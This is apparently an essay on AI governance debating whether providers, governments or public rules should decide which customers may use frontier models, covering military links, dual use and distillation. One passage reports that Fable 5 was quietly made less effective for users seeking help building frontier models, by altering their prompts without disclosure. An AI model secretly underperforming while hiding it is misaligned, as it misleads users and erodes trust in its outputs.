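Anthropic acts on the view that providers should choose their own customers. No law required its ownership rule, and the company wrote in the announcement that responsible AI companies "can and should take decisive action" to make the technology serve American and allied interests. Adam Thierer reaches a similar position because he distrusts the state. He argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for sweeping political control. Even the Trump administration has endorsed self-policing on some matters. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the companies would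 audit themselves through their boards, and that no regulator would collect reports or punish a breach.

Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, wants the government to decide, whatever its current abilities. He told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that sport separates the referee from the players and that "regulation should never come from industry". Writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson similarly objected to the unelected Amodei deciding how the armed forces may use Claude. He also quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who asked whether elected leaders or "corporate executives" should regulate the military. Thompson and Luckey were discussing the government as a customer, but their principle would cover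 foreign customers too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes furthest and proposes nationalising the companies.

Others want public rules that companies apply. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before the June order, called for a system modelled on American aviation safety. Outside testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block an unsafe model, with protections against political favouritism. Helen Toner, who heads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that neither side should have full control. She wants a technically capable agency. She also wants each company's strongest models assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, because companies in a hurry to launch will rush any check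 tied to a release. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set the standards.

All three wrote about which models a company may release. If the same division of labour applied to customers, the government would define what counts as a military link, for example, and Anthropic would apply that definition to each account.

The last group wants providers to do much less screening. *LLMs Should Be Common Carriers* (Vryonis) compares AI models to the telephone network, whose owners could charge for access but could not decide who made lawful calls. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a milder duty. Under it, a provider could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality, but could still turn away terrorists and criminals. A duty to serve is compatible with regulating the models themselves, and *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026) also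 asks the Senate for mandatory testing before deployment.

Two Chinese commentators, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, support none of these answers. They argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that Amodei's proposals closely match Anthropic's interests, because the company already does the costly testing that a new law would impose on smaller competitors. An earlier commentary from Fudan University rejected "unilaterally defined" security limits and called for multilateral decisions. No international body could review millions of accounts, but the complaint has merit, because many of the people affected by American access decisions have no vote in the United States.

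### Testing the case for providers

The argument for leaving these judgements to providers is that they see the traffic, can act within hours and may choose their own customers.

A provider sees its direct customers' prompts, which no agency routinely does. It sees much less when a customer comes through a reseller, or through Bedrock, where Amazon now keeps the prompts. Traffic also reveals little about the customer's circumstances. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns of "authority without consequence". The provider knows the model best, but it may not know the customer's contracts, regulations or internal approvals, and it does not answer for the result. Wang would let providers restrict dangerous capabilities but give the organisation using the model the final say over each action. That arrangement suits a bank deciding whether an AI agent may move money, but it suits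 the pump-controller exploit less well, because a missed case would harm people in the town who have no connection to the laboratory.

Providers' speed matters mainly because there are so many accounts to judge. Anthropic bans millions of them, and no agency could examine each one. The government can be just as fast in a single urgent case. The order that took Fable 5 offline came a day after Jassy raised the problem. Speed is a better reason for letting a provider act first than for letting it make the final decision.

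American law mostly lets companies choose their customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that refusing to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal, even for a monopoly. But this freedom is easier to defend when customers can switch to another provider. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled almost 90% of the business market for general-purpose models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes a pattern called "open early / closed late", in which a provider offers generous access until customers depend on it, then tightens the terms. In March, Brookings thought that a software developer who lost one model could still switch to another American model or a Chinese one. Switching may be harder for a company that one provider suspects of being a military front, because the other providers can act on the same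 suspicion.

### The conflict of interest

Critics of letting providers make these judgements say that companies lack access to government intelligence, are not accountable to voters and profit from some refusals. Companies do lack this intelligence, but an agency can partly fix that by passing on a warning. The gap also matters less when the evidence is in the provider's own logs.

Banks and pharmacies also turn customers away, and nobody elects their managers. The objection that AI companies are unelected has more force when a company's choice works as public policy. Closing 5,000 fake accounts is an ordinary business decision, but refusing every company under Chinese control resembles foreign policy that voters cannot reverse. Thompson adds that no government will tolerate a private power that rivals its own. That may be a correct prediction of how Washington will behave, but it is no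 reason to think Washington would judge customers well.

The commercial objection is the most serious, because Anthropic has already refused customers for competitive reasons. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the same kinds of customer. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. According to Brookings, Anthropic also blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, in January 2026.

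Anthropic's terms let it refuse access to competitors, including American companies such as OpenAI and xAI that are not fronts for a foreign military. A company that refuses its American rivals has the same commercial motive to refuse Chinese ones.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told users if its safeguards had passed a request about cyberattacks or biology to a weaker model. But if a user asked for help building frontier AI models, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective without saying so, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic said the model could otherwise speed up other developers whose models might have weaker safeguards. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert called the hidden restriction a "market entrenchment" tactic, although he accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters. Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with a visible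 one within two days of the release. Thompson, in an essay that Gruber (2026) quotes, concluded that Anthropic believes nobody else should be making frontier models. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the restriction affected few users and Anthropic quickly stopped hiding it.

Anthropic may have sincerely believed its safety reason, but safety and profit both favoured the restriction, so an outsider could not tell which had produced it. Distillation raises the same problem, because a provider that accuses a rival of theft may also persuade the government to restrict that rival. Fudan University argues that American companies want the state to protect investments that cheap copying would devalue. It adds that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were also trained on the output of GPT models, yet only Chinese companies are accused of theft. The technique is comparable, but neither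 university project used thousands of fake accounts.

A judgement made under a conflict of interest is less trustworthy, but it may still be right. Critics can also have conflicts of interest. Techdirt quotes a report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared tighter restrictions would cement Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead. Several of those companies make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use such models.

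### Testing the case for government

Supporters of government judgement can argue that governments have secret information, democratic authority and the power to apply one rule to everyone. The secret information is most useful when an agency shares enough of it for someone else to check, but agencies often refuse.

A law that Congress has passed has the most democratic authority, and a private letter or phone call has much less. In June, members of the House had to write to Lutnick to ask for the factual basis of his order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving quietly from open politics into national security. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

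A single rule would have an advantage, because a customer refused by one provider can go to another, as the virology platform did after Anthropic banned it. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The government could bind every American provider, but not the developers of Chinese models. In June, however, it put export controls on one company's models, and Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to control others with comparable hacking abilities.

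This is partly why critics suspected political favour. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls the Pentagon's earlier sanctions unconstitutional retaliation. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, observed that some investors who had condemned a much milder Biden-era order defended this one. But hostility to Anthropic cannot explain everything, because officials were soon limiting OpenAI too, as Combs (2026) reported on 29 June in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but found it hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or dislike of Anthropic.

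Secrecy makes that suspicion harder to dispel. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by security researchers, accepts that states may regulate AI companies but asks for a more transparent process.

The government is also slow where clear rules would help most. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and AI changes enormously in that time. Commerce acted quickly against Fable 5, but without a published standard. Writing as Mozilla's chief technology officer in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian thought the public should have been arguing about this "total lack of rules".

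Much of the harm from a bad decision falls on allies and foreign researchers. In a post that the newsletter thezvi reproduced, Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "baffling" that officials would export advanced chips to China but bar Britain from the best American models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order signalled to foreign customers that they should not build their future on American AI. Rozenshtein feared that lasting controls on model weights would make it very difficult for AI companies to employ the foreign talent they need.

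Nationalisation would remove the profit motive but not solve these problems. It would also remove a check on the government, because a state-owned provider would be unlikely to sue the Pentagon as Anthropic did.

### Dividing the judgements

The three judgements depend on different facts, and mistakes in each harm different people, so there is little reason to give them all to the same decision-maker.

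| | Military links | Dual use | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the decisive fact? | The government, if the tie is secret; otherwise anyone who checks the records | The customer, who knows the purpose | The provider sees the traffic; the customer knows whether it trained a model |
| Who suffers from a wrongful refusal? | The customer | The customer and people who need its work | The customer |
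| Who suffers from a missed case? | The public, including in allied countries | The public | Mainly the provider |
| Who can hold the decision-maker to account? | Courts and Congress, if the government decides | Few outsiders, unless the law sets limits | Few outsiders, unless someone independent reviews the case |
| Who should decide? | The government defines the link and the provider applies the definition | The provider, within legal limits on the most dangerous help | The provider in cases of fraud; an outside reviewer in disputes over competition |

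Deciding which ties to a foreign army should disqualify a customer is a matter of foreign policy, so the government should publish a definition of those ties detailed enough for providers to use. For example, it could settle whether one department's military contract counts against a whole university. Providers would apply the definition to ordinary accounts, and officials would supply secret evidence in the few cases that needed it.

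Accountability is another reason for the government to make this judgement. Xiaomi and Hesai could challenge the Pentagon in court, while a company that Anthropic refuses has few grounds to sue. A provider could still refuse more customers than the definition required if it said openly that this was a precaution. The pump laboratory would then know before applying whether the aerospace department's contract mattered.

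Neither a provider nor an agency can be sure what a dual-use customer intends. The government may know about a particular threat, but it cannot read millions of prompts, and few people would want it to. Providers should therefore decide individual cases, using verification to learn more about the customer's purpose. But a provider suffers little of the harm when it wrongly refuses a customer or wrongly grants access. David Friedberg, the founder of the agricultural genomics company Ohalo, said in June that his research team had lost access to Fable for gene-editing work without a clear explanation, according to The Monexus (2026). The cause was probably Fable 5's original biology classifier rather than a judgement about Ohalo.

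Friedberg also said that American open models were not as good as Chinese ones. An American provider that is too lax puts the public at risk, but if he is right, one that is too strict may push legitimate researchers towards models without its safeguards. The law should therefore specify what help providers must not give unverified customers, and outside testers should check whether the safeguards block that help and how much harmless work they also block.

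Requiring AI companies to answer every lawful request would be a mistake for dual use, because it may be lawful to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. Vryonis's comparison with telephone companies does not hold here, because a telephone company carries the caller's words, whereas a model writes the answer.

In distillation cases, the provider can see the traffic best but also has the strongest conflict of interest, so it helps to treat fraud and competition separately. A provider should be free to close fake accounts on its own evidence, because someone who lied to open an account has a weak claim to keep it. If a customer uses its own name and the dispute is about whether its product competes with the provider's, an arbitrator with no stake in the outcome should decide. The pump laboratory could then have an arbitrator, rather than Anthropic, rule on whether a waterworks inspection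 tool competes with Claude.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would go further and bar providers from cutting off a customer for competing with them in other areas. That rule seems right for Windsurf, which built an application on top of Claude. It would be too strict if it also protected a company that trains a replacement for Claude on Claude's answers.

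Comparing how a provider treats similar customers would help an arbitrator identify its motive. Suppose two companies each send a million coding prompts and save every answer. One sells a coding assistant, and the other is a bank testing its own software. If the provider closes only the first account, citing distillation, and cannot point to any other difference between the two companies, it is probably protecting its coding business.

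Sanctioning a company accused of copying a model is a separate decision from closing its account. Closing the account removes one supplier, but putting the company on the Entity List restricts its dealings with many companies that had no part in the dispute. The government should make the sanctions decision under a public standard and treat the provider's accusation as one party's evidence.

### When the government declines to act

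Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that engineers at a foreign missile design bureau are using an account in the name of a Singapore trading firm, because the users' names, working hours and file labels match the bureau's. Anthropic tells the Commerce Department, which does nothing.

The government's silence is hard to interpret. Officials may have better evidence that the firm is innocent, or may want to watch the account without alerting its users. They may also lack the staff to respond, or want to avoid a dispute during trade talks, like those that preceded the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Anthropic should ask whether officials have evidence that clears the firm, but it cannot conclude from their silence that the firm is innocent.

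If providers decide, Anthropic closes the account. If only the government may decide, Anthropic has to keep helping people it believes are designing missiles, which is hard to accept. A duty to serve every lawful customer could have the same result. A 90% probability might well satisfy the "high probability" test in export law, but no court has settled whether access to a model is an export. A milder duty to serve, like Ramzanali and Rajan's, would probably let Anthropic refuse, because it is reasonable to refuse a disguised missile bureau.

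If the government has already published a definition of a military link, Anthropic can apply that definition to its own evidence and close an account without waiting for permission. A public rule can therefore help a company act when officials have not, as well as restrain a company that is biased.

Anthropic's right to refuse would cover only its own service, however strong its evidence. In January 2026, as the government moved to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, Amodei said that doing so was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He could deny Chinese companies access to Claude and argue against the policy, but he had no right to stop Nvidia's shipments. In the missile case, Anthropic could likewise tell other providers which network addresses the engineers had used, where the law allows, but each provider should decide for itself whether to serve the firm.

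If the trading firm were openly using Claude to build a rival model, Anthropic might be just as sure of the facts, but it would be judging a competitor. If the government declined to act, Anthropic could still enforce its contract, but the firm should be able to take the dispute to the arbitrator.

### When the government demands an exclusion

Suppose an official telephones Anthropic and demands that it drop a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic has checked the company's ownership and contracts and sees only a 5% chance that the company is working for a foreign military. The example is plausible, since the Council on Foreign Relations notes that some people blame the June order on a dispute over such a company.

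Anthropic should consider what the demand adds to its evidence before deciding whether to obey. If the official is relaying a warning from a careful agency whose warnings multiply the odds of guilt by 20, the probability of guilt rises from 5% to about 51%. Anthropic could then reasonably suspend the company's access to the most dangerous capabilities while it asked for details. If the agency is careless and its warnings only triple the odds, the probability rises to about 14%. Anthropic would then have good reason to keep serving the company, unless a missed case would be much worse than a wrongful refusal. If the official's real complaint is that the company's chairman criticised the president, the probability should stay at 5%.

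Anthropic would have to obey a lawful order even if it were sure that the company was innocent. It could then challenge the order in court and, unless the law required secrecy, tell the company about it. If Anthropic received only a telephone call without legal force, it could choose how to respond, and its choice would depend on which of the four answers it followed.

If providers decide, Anthropic may refuse the demand, but it may also conclude that one foreign customer is not worth a dispute with its regulator. If the government makes the final decision, the Korean company loses its access even though the only party that has examined its records thinks it is innocent. With a published rule, Anthropic can ask the official which tie the company has and how that tie meets the definition. An official who cannot answer has to withdraw the demand, issue a formal order or admit to making an exception.

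A duty to serve worked badly in the missile case, but it works well here. If the law forbade Anthropic to drop a customer without a proper reason, the company could tell the official that it needed a legal order before doing so. The duty would therefore protect Anthropic from pressure as well as protecting the customer.

Congress could combine the duty with a public rule. The government would define the main grounds for refusal, providers would apply them, and a provider that refused a customer for any other reason would have to defend its decision to an outside reviewer. Anthropic could still drop the missile engineers on its own evidence, but a phone call alone would not justify dropping the Korean company. This would not help a customer whom the government excluded by secret order, who would also need a right of appeal to someone outside the agency.
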